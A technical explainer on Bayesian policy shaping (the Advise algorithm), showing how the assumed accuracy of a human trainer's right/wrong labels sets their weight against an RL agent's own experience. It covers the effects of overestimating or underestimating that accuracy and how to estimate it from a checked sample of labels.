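# Wrong and learned values of the trainer-accuracy parameter in Bayesian policy shaping

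## How policy shaping uses the probability that a label is correct

Policy shaping is a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A person watches the agent and labels some of its actions "right" or "wrong", and the agent treats those labels as direct evidence about which action is best. Because people sometimes mislabel actions, the Bayesian form of policy shaping uses a single number, the probability that a label is correct, to determine how much a label counts.

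### The agent and its trainer

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) lists the parts of this process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

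Many agents look for it through Q-values. Q(s,a) estimates the total discounted reward that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. In ordinary Q-learning the agent takes the action, receives reward r, lands in state s′, and moves its estimate part of the way towards what it has just seen:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s,a) + α·(r + γ·max Q(s′,a′))

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The procedure can take very many tries, and a trainer's labels might reduce that number.

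A label can be turned into extra reward, say +1 for "right" and −1 for "wrong", but the label doesn't determine how large that reward should be relative to the task's own rewards. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) used a small Pac-Man game in which a food pellet earns 10 points, a win 500 and a loss −500. It tested a rival method, Action Biasing, which adds a reward for feedback to the Q-values when the agent chooses an action. A reward of 1000 per label beat learning with no trainer when the trainer labelled half the actions and was correct 80% of the time, but did far worse than that baseline when the trainer labelled every action and was correct only 55% of the time. The size of the reward was acting as an implicit setting for the trainer's accuracy.

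Policy shaping treats the label as information about the policy instead of converting it into a reward. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore classifies it as guidance that acts on the policy, separate from methods in which the agent maximises predicted human approval instead of the task's reward.

### What Advise assumes

Advise is the algorithm that Griffith and colleagues built on this idea. Two quantities describe the trainer. The consistency C is the probability that a label agrees with the optimal policy. The feedback likelihood L is the probability that the trainer labels a given action at all. In the authors' picture the trainer knows the right answer, and noise between the trainer and the agent flips some of the labels. C therefore describes the labels and has nothing to do with how confident the trainer feels. Cederborg,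 Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, spell out the landmarks: C = 1 is a flawless teacher, C = 0.5 a random one, and C = 0 a perfectly inverse one. (One sentence of the 2013 paper describes C as the chance of a mistake. That is a slip, and the formulas use it the other way round.)

The derivation needs several assumptions:

- Errors are symmetric. The trainer calls the best action "right" with probability C, and calls any other action "wrong" with the same probability C.
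- Errors are independent. One mistaken label does not make the next mistake more likely.
- Each state has exactly one best action, which is the one the trainer has in mind.
- A label refers to the action the agent has just performed.

L, the probability that the trainer comments on an action, appears in none of the formulas. If the trainer is equally likely to comment on good and bad actions, L multiplies the likelihood of every hypothesis by the same factor and cancels, so silence provides no evidence about whether an action was good. Real people may mean something by silence, though. Cederborg and colleagues recruited 26 volunteers, who stayed silent about 30% of the time, and then tested different interpretations of that silence.

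Independence is the weakest assumption on the list. Cederborg and colleagues concede that a person who misjudges an action in one state may well misjudge the same pair again, and the formulas below would treat each repetition as independent evidence. At C = 0.8, repeating one mistake five times produces odds of about a thousand to one in favour of a bad action.

The assumption of a single best action is also artificial. Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping with an oracle, a program that simulates a trainer by using a good policy to label actions, with a chosen C and L. Where a state had several equally good actions, they subtracted 10 points from all but one of them so that the assumption held. Cederborg and colleagues later found that agents trained on their volunteers' labels had higher average scores than agents trained on an oracle's (462 against 444 on one Pac-Man board, 413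 against 372 on another). They attribute this to the oracle having only one winning policy, which led it to mark down other moves that would also have won.

### From labels to probabilities

Take one action in one state, and suppose the trainer has called it "right" u times and "wrong" v times. If the action is in fact the best one, every "right" is a correct label and every "wrong" an error, so the probability of that record is proportional to C^u·(1−C)^v. If it is not the best, the roles swap and the probability is proportional to C^v·(1−C)^u. The number of orders in which the labels could have arrived is the same in both cases and drops out. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

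P(best) = C^u·(1−C)^v / (C^u·(1−C)^v + C^v·(1−C)^u)

Dividing top and bottom by C^v·(1−C)^v leaves only the difference between the two counts, the net label count Δ = u − v:

P(best) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1−C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, this probability is 0.64/0.68, or about 94%. If C is known, only the difference between the two counts matters, so seven "right" labels and five "wrong" ones give the same answer as two "right" and none "wrong". The full counts matter when C is uncertain, because seven "right" and five "wrong" suggests a much less accurate trainer.

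This formula considers each action by itself. If only one action can be best, a label on any action bears on all the others. Suppose action a is the best one in state s. Its own labels then contribute C^u·(1−C)^v as before, while every other action j contributes C^v·(1−C)^u with its own counts. Multiplying these together and removing the factors common to all hypotheses gives the formula that Advise uses for the feedback policy π_F, the probability of each action being best judged from labels alone:

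π_F(s,a) ∝ C^Δ(s,a) · (1−C)^(sum of Δ(s,j) over all j ≠ a)

The sign ∝ matters, because these numbers do not add up to one until somebody divides each of them by their total. A little algebra makes the result easier to read. Divide every action's number by (1−C) raised to the sum of all the Δ in the state, which is the same for every action, and what remains is (C/(1−C))^Δ(s,a). Writing w = ln(C/(1−C)), this becomes

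π_F(s,a) = e^(w·Δ(s,a)) / (sum over all actions b of e^(w·Δ(s,b)))

This is a softmax, a function that exponentiates a list of scores and rescales the results to add up to one. The scores here are the net label counts, and w is the weight of a label. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) write the feedback policy as C^Δ·(1−C)^(−Δ), which is the same expression before rescaling.

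Both formulas are called Advise, but they behave differently. Zhang and colleagues give the single-action formula as the policy, and Cederborg and colleagues multiply it into the agent's own action probabilities. The single-action formula gives an unlabelled action a value of 0.5 and a heavily praised one a value of at most 1, so praise can at most double an action's probability relative to an unlabelled one. In a state with four actions, an agent with no other information would choose the praised action at most 40% of the time, however many times the trainer said "right". Under the several-action formula, that figure approaches 100% with repeated praise. In their reply to referees, published on the NIPS page for *Policy Shaping*, Griffith and colleagues explain that if only one action can be best, praise for one also counts against the others. They added that a trainer who praises two good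 actions will still raise both above the bad ones, but more slowly.

### The label weight

The trainer's reliability affects policy shaping only through w, the amount that one label adds to the log-odds for or against an action. Equivalently, one label multiplies those odds by e^w.

| C | Label weight w | One label multiplies the odds by | Net "right" labels for odds of 99 to 1 over an unlabelled action |
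|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | never |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 23 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 99 | 1 |

The weight rises faster as C approaches 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.55 adds 0.2 to the weight, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.4. At C = 1 the weight would be infinite and a single label would permanently decide whether the agent treats an action as right, which is why the formula needs C strictly between 0 and 1. The weight is negative when C is below 0.5. A trainer with C = 0.2 has w = −1.39, so a "right" from that trainer counts against the action as strongly as a "right" at C = 0.8 counts for it. An agent that knows its trainer is usually wrong can therefore learn as much from the labels as it would from a trainer who is right equally often.

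Griffith and colleagues note that with L above zero and C anywhere except 0.5, enough labels will eventually identify the best policy. The number of labels needed depends steeply on C. A label on the best action raises its log-odds by w with probability C and lowers them by w with probability 1−C, so the average gain is (2C−1)·w. This gain is 0.83 at C = 0.8 and 0.02 at C = 0.55, so a trainer with C = 0.55 has to supply about forty times as many labels as one with C = 0.8 for the same expected gain.

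### Combining labels with experience

Meanwhile the agent is learning from reward, and this gives it a second set of probabilities, the experience policy π_R. Advise multiplies the two, action by action, and rescales:

π ∝ π_R × π_F

The justification is a standard result about pooling evidence, which Griffith and colleagues take from *Combining probabilities* (Bailer-Jones and Smith, 2011), a technical note for astronomers. If two sets of data each yield a probability for the same hypothesis, the probability given both sets is proportional to the product of those probabilities divided by the prior. When every action starts out equally likely to be best, the prior is the same for all of them and cancels out. A designer who starts from unequal priors has to divide by the prior, or it will be counted twice.

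The result also requires that, given which action is best, the labels carry no further information about the rewards the agent received (conditional independence). A trainer who judges moves by how the game turned out breaks this condition. For example, a lucky escape from the ghost raises the agent's Q-value and also earns a "right" label, so the product counts the same luck twice as evidence.

One referee of the 2013 paper objected that multiplication gives both sources equal weight even when one is less reliable. The authors answered that each distribution already reflects the reliability of its source. When C is close to one half, π_F is nearly flat, so multiplying by it changes almost nothing. This answer is right if each distribution represents its own uncertainty accurately, which takes some work to achieve for π_R.

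An ordinary Q-value is a single number that doesn't show how sure the agent is. Griffith and colleagues therefore used a method that Dearden, Friedman and Russell introduced in *Bayesian Q-learning* (1998) for deciding when an agent should explore. The method treats the total future reward from each state and action as normally distributed, with an unknown mean, which is the Q-value, and an unknown precision (the inverse of the variance). It stores the agent's beliefs about both as a normal-gamma distribution, which takes four numbers. To find the probability that an action is best, the agent draws one plausible Q-value for every action from its current beliefs, notes which action has the highest, and repeats this many times. An action's π_R is the share of these rounds in which it has the highest value.

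These probabilities are approximate. Dearden and colleagues treat beliefs about different states and actions as independent, which they say is likely to be false, since the value of one state depends on the values of the states that follow it. Griffith and colleagues found that the method becomes certain too quickly, and they corrected it with an exploration parameter tuned by hand, at 0.5 for Pac-Man and 0.0001 for their other game, Frogger. When π_R is overconfident, the labels have little influence, just as they would if C were low.

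Cederborg and colleagues used a simpler method, Boltzmann exploration, in which an action's probability is proportional to e^(Q/τ) for a constant τ called the temperature. This probability is used for exploring and is not an estimate of the probability that the action is best. Combining it with the several-action formula gives each action the exponent Q/τ + w·Δ. The temperature therefore reintroduces an exchange rate between labels and reward, with one net label worth τ·w points of expected reward. With their settings of τ = 1.5 and C = 0.7, that would be about 1.3 points, in a game where one pellet is worth 10.

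### One state worked through

Suppose an agent can move north, east, south or west, and its trainer has C = 0.8, so each net label multiplies the odds by 4. The trainer has labelled north "right" three times and "wrong" once, east "right" once, and west "wrong" once. The agent has drawn 1,000 sets of Q-values from its own experience, and east had the highest value in 500 of them.

| Action | Δ | 4^Δ | π_F | π_R | π_R × 4^Δ | Combined π |
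|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | 16 | 0.753 | 0.20 | 3.200 | 0.590 |
| East | 1 | 4 | 0.188 | 0.50 | 2.000 | 0.369 |
| South | 0 | 1 | 0.047 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.037 |
| West | −1 | 0.25 | 0.012 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.005 |

The original formula gives the same feedback policy. For north it yields 0.8² × 0.2⁰ = 0.64, and for the other three 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing each value by the sum, 0.85, reproduces the π_F column.

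Based on experience alone, the agent would favour east, but the labels have moved it to north. This shift depends on C. North has one more net label than east, while experience favours east by 5 to 2, so north leads only if a single label multiplies the odds by more than 2.5, which requires C to be above about 0.71. At C = 0.55, with the same labels and experience, the agent chooses east 51% of the time and north 25%.

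Griffith and colleagues knew the correct value of C in their 2013 experiments because they set the oracle's accuracy themselves. They also ran one test with deliberately wrong values, and they named estimating C during learning as a primary direction for future work because they suspected that a fixed value might not be enough for real people. Cederborg and colleagues used human teachers and fixed C at 0.7 for all of them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021) list the need to know C before any labels arrive as a major limitation of Advise. Erskine and colleagues make the same criticism four years later, and both groups offer ways to estimate C while the agent trains.

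## What goes wrong when the assumed accuracy is too high or too low

A designer who does not know C must still give Advise an assumed consistency, Ĉ, which has its own label weight, ŵ = ln(Ĉ/(1−Ĉ)). For each net label, the agent then adds ŵ to the log-odds instead of w, which raises the correct odds to the power ŵ/w. Suppose C = 0.8 and one action leads another by two net labels. The correct odds are 16 to 1, but an agent with Ĉ = 0.55 arrives at about 1.5 to 1, and an agent with Ĉ = 0.99 arrives at 9,801 to 1.

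For a trainer who is right more often than not, a wrong Ĉ can have three effects:

- If Ĉ is too low but still above one half, ŵ/w lies between 0 and 1, and labels count for too little.
- If Ĉ is too high, ŵ/w is greater than 1, and a few labels produce more confidence than they justify.
- If Ĉ is below one half while C is above it (or the reverse), ŵ/w is negative, and more labels make the agent surer of the wrong action.

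The table shows this for a trainer with C = 0.8, using figures calculated from the formula rather than experimental results. The third column gives the net number of labels needed to reverse a 10 to 1 preference from experience for one action over another. The last column gives the best action's probability after the trainer has mistakenly called it "wrong" once, in a state with four actions and a uniform experience policy, where each action starts at 0.25.

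| Ĉ | ŵ/w | Net labels to overturn a 10-to-1 belief | Best action's probability after one mistaken "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.14 | 12 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 3 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 0.077 |
| 0.9 | 1.58 | 2 | 0.036 |
| 0.99 | 3.31 | 1 | 0.0034 |

### Too low: wasted labels

An agent with Ĉ = 0.55 needs twelve net labels to change which action it prefers, where two would have been enough. Each label from a trainer with C = 0.8 adds 0.6 of a net label on average, so the trainer has to give about 20 labels, six times as many as the between three and four that would otherwise be needed.

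Underestimating the trainer's accuracy does limited damage. The labels still push the policy in the right direction, so at worst the agent learns roughly as if it had no trainer. That matters little in a game the agent can lose a thousand times, but a lot in a task where each exploratory mistake breaks something.

*Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies* (Sahni, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) reports experiments that all underestimated the trainers' accuracy, though they didn't test the effect of doing so. The agents learned on small grids with a goal worth 10 points and pits worth −10. Their simulated trainers commented 30% of the time and always in line with at least one optimal policy. The agents nevertheless assumed that an optimal action would earn "right" with probability 0.7 and "wrong" with probability 0.3, and that any other action would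 earn "right" with probability 0.2 and "wrong" with probability 0.6. (The last two add up to 0.8, which is probably a misprint.) With the printed values, a "right" multiplied an action's odds of being optimal by 3.5 and a "wrong" halved them, which is very cautious for trainers this reliable.

On a grid with one safe route and one lined with pits, the agents still learned to earn an average reward statistically indistinguishable from optimal. They did so after episode 109 when the trainer favoured the risky route, and after episode 177 when the trainer approved of both. Sahni and colleagues used the same assumed probabilities in every run, so their results don't show how many extra episodes the agents needed because those values were cautious.

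### Too high: the mistakes count too

An agent with Ĉ = 0.99 treats one label in a hundred as wrong, but if C is really 0.8, one in five is. With Ĉ = 0.99, a single contradicting label turns odds of 10 to 1 for a belief into odds of 9.9 to 1 against it.

Suppose the 10-to-1 belief was correct and the trainer keeps labelling the two actions indefinitely. By a standard result about random walks, the chance that mistaken labels will at some point outnumber correct ones by k is ((1−C)/C)^k, which is 0.25^k at C = 0.8. An agent with Ĉ = 0.99 abandons its correct belief when k = 1, so the chance that it ever does so is 1 in 4. The chance is 1 in 16 with Ĉ = 0.8 (k = 2) and about 1 in 17 million with Ĉ = 0.55 (k = 12).

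Most of these reversals would be temporary if the agent kept receiving labels on both actions, because correct labels outnumber mistaken ones in the long run. But in policy shaping, the agent receives labels only on the actions it performs, so its current beliefs affect which labels it gets later.

After one mistaken "wrong", an agent with Ĉ = 0.55 tries the best action about once in every 5 visits to the state (last column of the table). With Ĉ = 0.8 it tries the action once in 13 visits, and with Ĉ = 0.99 once in 298. New labels and rewards could correct the mistake, but the agent gets them for that action only when it tries it. If the trainer comments on half of all actions, the wait for the next label is twice as long, about 600 visits at Ĉ = 0.99. The Q-value for the action also stays the same until the agent tries it again.

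Mistaken praise is much less of a problem than mistaken blame, which is hard to correct because the agent avoids the blamed action. Suppose the trainer calls a bad action "right" by mistake. With Ĉ = 0.99, the agent now chooses that action 97% of the time, so the trainer has many chances to label it again. Four out of five of those labels will be "wrong", and on average it takes fewer than two further labels to cancel the error.

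An action that the agent has almost stopped choosing can still recover in other ways. Only differences in Δ matter in the several-action formula, so the best action also becomes more likely when the other actions receive "wrong" labels. With C = 0.8 and Ĉ near 1, it takes about five labels on average for all three other actions to fall to the best action's net count, which returns its probability to one in four. Those five labels take about ten visits if the trainer comments on half of all actions, and about 500 if the trainer comments on one in a hundred. Reward can also help, since an action that gets the agent killed will soon become unlikely under the experience policy. The best action is most likely to remain unchosen when the trainer rarely comments and another action gives a reasonably high reward.

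The single-action formula, which Cederborg and colleagues used, doesn't remove the problem, because it limits the effect of praise but not of blame. With Ĉ = 0.99, one mistaken "wrong" would leave the best of four actions with a probability of 0.0066, compared with 0.17 at their setting of 0.7.

### Assuming a perfect trainer

Griffith and colleagues define C as strictly between 0 and 1, yet one of the values they tried for Ĉ was 1.0. Taken literally, that value means labels are never wrong, so the same action in the same state cannot be labeled both "right" and "wrong". If it is, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. With a true C of 0.8, two labels on the same action in the same state disagree 32% of the time, so the agent would run into this problem almost immediately.

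Their program must have used some convention to get past it. The natural one is to take the limit as Ĉ approaches 1. The label weight then grows without limit, so all the probability goes to the action with the highest net label count (praise minus blame), and the experience policy decides only between tied actions. After one label, the agent would give up a 10,000-to-1 belief as readily as a 10-to-1 belief. It can still recover from a contradiction, because the next label changes the counts again.

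This rule is less reckless than "assume the trainer is perfect" suggests, because any Ĉ above one half gives the same ranking of actions by net label count. Ĉ controls how much weight the agent gives that ranking and how much reward it takes to override it.

### On the wrong side of one half

Suppose the trainer has C = 0.2, perhaps because the two buttons are swapped, and the agent assumes 0.8, so ŵ/w is −1. When the agent performs a bad action, the trainer labels it "right" four times out of five. After ten labels the expected net count is +6, and the agent favours that action over an unlabelled one by 4,096 to 1. It therefore keeps performing the bad action and receiving mostly positive labels for it.

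When C is below one half and Ĉ is above it, more labels make matters worse, whereas they help an agent whose Ĉ is too high but on the correct side of one half. Each label on the best action changes that action's log-odds by ŵ·(2C−1) on average, which is negative in this case however cautious Ĉ is. If C = 0.45 and Ĉ = 0.55, a difference of only 0.1, the log-odds fall slowly, by about 0.02 per label. But after 500 labels on the best action, its expected net count is −50 and the odds against it are above 20,000 to 1. A more cautious Ĉ slows this drift, which gives the agent more time in which it might learn the truth from reward.

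Whether reward can outweigh feedback depends partly on how the agent estimates π_R. If it uses 1,000 draws of its Q-values, the estimated odds cannot exceed 999 to 1 unless an action gets a probability of exactly zero. At Ĉ = 0.8, five net labels give odds of 1,024 to 1, which is enough to override any estimate that isn't zero. If an action is never the best in 1,000 draws, its π_R is zero and so is the product, so no amount of praise can bring it back until it is the best in at least one draw of a later set.

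Yamagata and colleagues, who held Ĉ at 0.8 for trainers of various accuracies, report that an incorrect value had a "severe impact" on performance.

### The 2013 experiment with wrong values

Griffith and colleagues tested how much a wrong Ĉ matters in Pac-Man and Frogger. Their oracle labelled half of the agent's actions (L = 0.5) and was correct 80% of the time. They ran Advise with Ĉ values of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.55, and averaged 500 runs of 300 episodes for each value in each game.

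Agents with the low value, Ĉ = 0.55, lost most of the benefit of having a trainer, and their learning curves in both games looked much like those of the agent with no trainer. Agents with the high value, Ĉ = 1.0, learned faster than agents with the correct value. The overestimate "boosted" learning rates according to the published paper, and "slightly boosted" them according to a shorter version by Griffith and colleagues.

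Advise did not have much benefit to lose from a wrong Ĉ. With the correct Ĉ and the same L and C, it improved on the agent with no trainer by 13% of the maximum possible cumulative reward in Pac-Man (standard deviation 8 points) and by 22% in Frogger (standard deviation 6 points).

Griffith and colleagues don't explain why an agent would do better with a wrong value of Ĉ than with the right one, but the way Advise picks actions is probably part of the answer. It chooses each action with a probability equal to its belief that the action is best, which helps it explore but lowers its score. In the worked example with four directions, the agent believed that north was best with probability 0.59 and east with probability 0.37, and it chose them at those rates. If these beliefs are accurate, it picks the best action 49% of the time, whereas with Ĉ = 0.99 and the same labels it would go north 97.5%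 of the time and be right 58% of the time. The overconfident agent scores higher on this visit, but it almost never finds out whether east was better. That may matter little over 300 episodes in a small game with labels on half of all actions.

Two features of the experiment may have limited the harm from assuming too high an accuracy. Bayesian Q-learning tends to be overconfident, so giving the labels too much weight may have restored the balance between labels and experience. The oracle's errors were also independent of one another, so a few more labels usually cancelled them. With C = 0.8, a single label is wrong 20% of the time, but the majority of five labels is wrong only 6% of the time, and the majority of eleven about 1%.

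Another result from the same paper supports this reading. Action Biasing, which turns labels into rewards, beat Advise in Pac-Man under the same conditions, by 25% to 13%. Griffith and colleagues attribute this in part to its "overly influential feedback policy", which pushed the agent towards the goal without yet doing harm. Giving labels too much influence therefore helped with this fairly good trainer but did harm with the one who was right only 55% of the time. The test of wrong Ĉ values included only the fairly good trainer.

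### Whether to err high or low

From these results, Griffith and colleagues concluded that Ĉ should be "the closest overestimate of its true value" that the designer can find. They also warned that an overestimate can lead to a suboptimal policy, especially when feedback is very infrequent.

In the shorter version of the paper, Griffith and colleagues recommend an Ĉ as close as possible to the true value, with no preference for overestimates or underestimates. A referee of the NIPS submission then suggested that it is "probably best" to err upward, and the published paper uses nearly the same words. In their reply, Griffith and colleagues say that they adopted the minor text suggestions. The preference for overestimates therefore seems to rest on a referee's reading of one experiment with one trainer accuracy and one label frequency.

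The warning about infrequent feedback is plausible, but they did not test it. Suppose the agent visits a state once in each of 300 episodes. If the trainer comments on half of all actions, the agent collects about 150 labels there, enough for correct labels to outnumber many mistakes. If the trainer comments on one action in a hundred, the agent collects about three labels, which may all be for different actions. The same referee had asked for experiments with labels on fewer than 1% of actions. The lowest frequency in the paper is 10%, where the labels were always correct and Advise still did no better than the agent with no trainer (−1% in Pac-Man, +2% in Frogger). With so few labels, a designer has little to gain from giving them more weight, and doing so amplifies the errors if some labels are wrong.

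Overestimating Ĉ also does more harm in a larger game, because the same number of labels is spread over more states and each state gets fewer. Griffith and colleagues count it as an advantage of Advise that the correct Ĉ depends only on the trainer and does not change with the size of the game. Advise kept its lead without retuning in their larger version of Frogger, which had 33,360 states, but they gave it the correct Ĉ, so this run did not test an overestimate.

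#### The case for erring low

Research on related problems leads to the opposite advice. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) studies a learner that identifies the one true hypothesis in a set by asking yes-or-no questions with noisy answers. After each answer, the learner multiplies the weight of every hypothesis that agrees with it by 1−β and the weight of every other hypothesis by β, where β is the assumed error rate. With β = 1−Ĉ, this changes the odds just as a label does in Advise. The paper proves that if the assumed error rate is at least as high as the true one, the odds against the true hypothesis never grow on average. If the assumed rate is strictly higher and the learner can choose suitable questions, the probability of error shrinks exponentially.

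Applied to two actions in policy shaping, each label multiplies the odds against the better one by an average of

C·(1−Ĉ)/Ĉ + (1−C)·Ĉ/(1−Ĉ)

The first term covers correct labels and the second covers mistakes. For C = 0.8, this average is 0.90 at Ĉ = 0.55 and exactly 1 at the correct value of 0.8. It rises to 1.9 at Ĉ = 0.9 and about 20 at Ĉ = 0.99. The average is lowest, at 0.8, when Ĉ = 2/3, which gives each label half its correct weight.

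This standard is strict, and learning can still succeed without meeting it. At Ĉ = 0.99, the average is high because one label in five is wrong and multiplies the odds against the better action by 99. The other four divide those odds by 99. Most runs go well, but a minority go very badly. A designer who can restart a bad run may accept that risk, but one who trains a single agent once probably should not.

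Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry by experiment. Their learner tries to infer what a person wants from that person's demonstrations, comparisons or decisions to stop a robot. It assumes that people choose better options more often, and a rationality coefficient β (unrelated to the error rate above) sets how strong that tendency is. When a person compares two options that differ in reward by g, β·g is the log-odds of picking the better one and plays the same part as the label weight.

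Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with different values of β on small grids and gave the learner five pieces of feedback from which to infer the reward. When the simulated people were very noisy, a learner that assumed the default value of 1 did much worse than one that had estimated β. Underestimating β did less harm than overestimating it. The paper explains this with three short proofs, and similar reasoning applies to labels. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward remains a best fit to the feedback whatever β the learner assumes. A higher assumed β makes the learner more confident. If the person does make a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. A low value therefore does little harm when the person is perfect and reduces the harm when the person makes mistakes, so the paper recommends erring on the side of underestimating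 β.

Their learner had only five pieces of feedback and no reward of its own that could have exposed a mistake, whereas the 2013 agents had hundreds of labelled actions and a score. Both results can be right, and they most likely differ because the 2013 agents had more evidence to correct their mistakes.

Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, also tested what happens when a learner trusts its trainer too much. A simulated robot had to clean a table, and a trainer sometimes told it which action to take next. The robot followed this advice with a fixed probability, called obedience, so full obedience amounts to assuming a perfect trainer. The robot received advice on a quarter of the steps, and results were averaged over 100 agents for each setting. When the trainer was right only some of the time, robots that followed a quarter of the advice did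 much better than robots that followed all of it. Even advice that was 75% or 80% correct produced results close to learning alone, because a wrong action could end the episode with a penalty. With advice that was 95% correct, the robots did about as well as with perfect advice. When the trainer was right 75% of the time, more frequent advice slightly reduced the reward.

The apparent contradiction with the 2013 result, where full trust in an 80% accurate trainer helped, comes from how the robot used advice. It followed or ignored each piece separately instead of combining them, so later corrections could not outweigh a mistake, and more advice brought more mistakes. Advise accumulates labels, so it can tolerate an overestimate of the trainer's accuracy when there are many labels.

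#### What changes with human trainers

Adding up labels only helps if their errors differ, and a person often repeats the same errors. In the extreme case, a trainer who is right about 80% of moves gives the same verdict on a move every time. Five labels on that move then contain no more information than one, so the agent would have to give each label a fifth of its normal weight, which corresponds to Ĉ = 0.57. Although 80% of the trainer's labels would still be correct, Ĉ = 0.8 would be a serious overestimate in the formula.

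People also change what they reward. The referee who proposed erring upward gave the example of teaching a rat to pull a chain. The trainer first rewards the rat for going near the chain, later only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues replied that such labels guide exploration, and that the agent's own learned policy should take over when the labels stop. But Advise never discards old labels, so the praise for going near the chain stays in the net count. The higher Ĉ is, the more reward it takes to outweigh that praise.

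Cederborg and colleagues, who call C "perhaps the most important parameter", set it to 0.7 for their volunteers because they assumed that people's evaluations are significantly flawed but still useful. At that value, agents trained with labels given under open-ended instructions averaged 36 points more than agents with no teacher on one Pac-Man board and 59 more on the other. Cederborg and colleagues tried no other value, so 0.7 may have been far from the best choice.

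Another referee of the 2013 paper praised Advise for having a single parameter that is "not very" sensitive, which is fair for the middle of the range. For a trainer with C = 0.8, any Ĉ from 0.7 to 0.9 gives each label between 0.6 and 1.6 times its correct weight, and the agent needs two or three net labels to overturn a 10-to-1 belief. But raising Ĉ by 0.01 increases the label weight by about 0.06 near 0.8 and by 0.7 between 0.98 and 0.99, so the harm from overestimating grows quickly near the top of the range. A designer who expects independent errors and many labels per state can set Ĉ slightly above the best guess. With human trainers or sparse labels, a value below the best guess is safer, provided that the trainer is right more than half the time.

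## Choosing a value before training from a sample of checked labels

Before training begins, a designer can test the trainer by having them label some actions for which the designer already knows the right answer. The share of correct labels gives a first estimate of C, which the designer can use to tell whether the trainer is likely to be right more or less than half the time.

### Running the test

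1. Choose states where the best action is known, for example from a small version of the task that ordinary Q-learning can solve, or by asking an expert.
2. Have the trainer label a mixture of good and bad actions in those states.
3. Count the labels that agree with the known answers.
4. Convert the count into a range of plausible values for C, and then into a range of label weights.

The fourth step uses a Beta distribution, which describes beliefs about an unknown probability. Beta(a, b) has mean a/(a+b). If the designer starts with a uniform prior, which treats every C between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, then after x correct labels and y wrong ones the posterior is Beta(1+x, 1+y).

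If 16 out of 20 labels are correct, the result is Beta(17,5), with a mean of 17/22, or about 0.77. The mean is slightly below the raw share of 0.80 because the uniform prior acts like one extra correct label and one extra wrong one. The middle 95% of the distribution runs from 0.58 to 0.92, which puts the label weight ln(C/(1−C)) between 0.33 and 2.41. One label might therefore multiply the odds by as little as 1.4 or as much as 11.

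The table shows how this range shrinks as the test gets longer, for a trainer who gets 80% right. The weights come from unrounded values of C.

| Correct labels | 95% range for C | Label weight | One label multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 0.58 to 0.92 | 0.33 to 2.41 | 1.4 to 11 |
| 40 of 50 | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.70 to 2.06 | 2.0 to 7.9 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 0.90 to 1.87 | 2.5 to 6.5 |
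| 160 of 200 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 1.04 to 1.73 | 2.8 to 5.6 |

Checking ten times as many labels narrows the range of weights only to a third of its width. But even a small sample is usually enough to detect the worst error, a Ĉ on the wrong side of one half. After 16 correct labels out of 20, the probability that C is below 0.5 is about 0.4%, although after 6 out of 8 it is still 9%.

These ranges only allow for luck in which labels the trainer got right. The test can also mislead because it differs from training, and speed is one likely difference. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020), ten people gave yes/no labels to an agent in Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. Another ten suggested the agent's next action instead. The best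 policy is simple (keep accelerating in the direction the car is already moving), so the researchers could check everything people told the agent.

The suggestions were almost twice as accurate as the labels. Since suggestions can't be right more than 100% of the time, the labels' average accuracy can't have been much above one half, and labels that are right half the time are nearly useless to Advise. Bignold and colleagues suspect that many labels came too late. People had about half a second per step, and a late label counted towards the next action. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that human feedback typically lags by 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. A trainer who gets 80% right on still pictures could do much worse at full speed, so the test should run at the speed of training.

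Errors can also share a cause. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 211 people helped to plan a character's route past cliffs. Some read that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery. This changed the routes they favoured in all three kinds of feedback tested: choosing between routes, correcting a route, and placing obstacles to force a new plan. The trial didn't include right/wrong labels, but a trainer who wrongly thinks the ground is slippery would presumably mislabel every safe step along an edge.

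The test labels should therefore come from many different situations. Suppose the 20 labels were four repeats on each of five actions, and the trainer gave the same verdict on every repeat of an action. The sample then contains only five separate judgements, four of them correct. This gives Beta(5,2), with a range of 0.36 to 0.96, which no longer rules out a trainer who is usually wrong.

### Averaging over the uncertainty

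The simplest way to use the test result is to set Ĉ to the mean, 17/22. Each "right" label on an action then multiplies the odds that it is the best one by 3.4, so three such labels give odds of 3.4³, or about 39 to 1.

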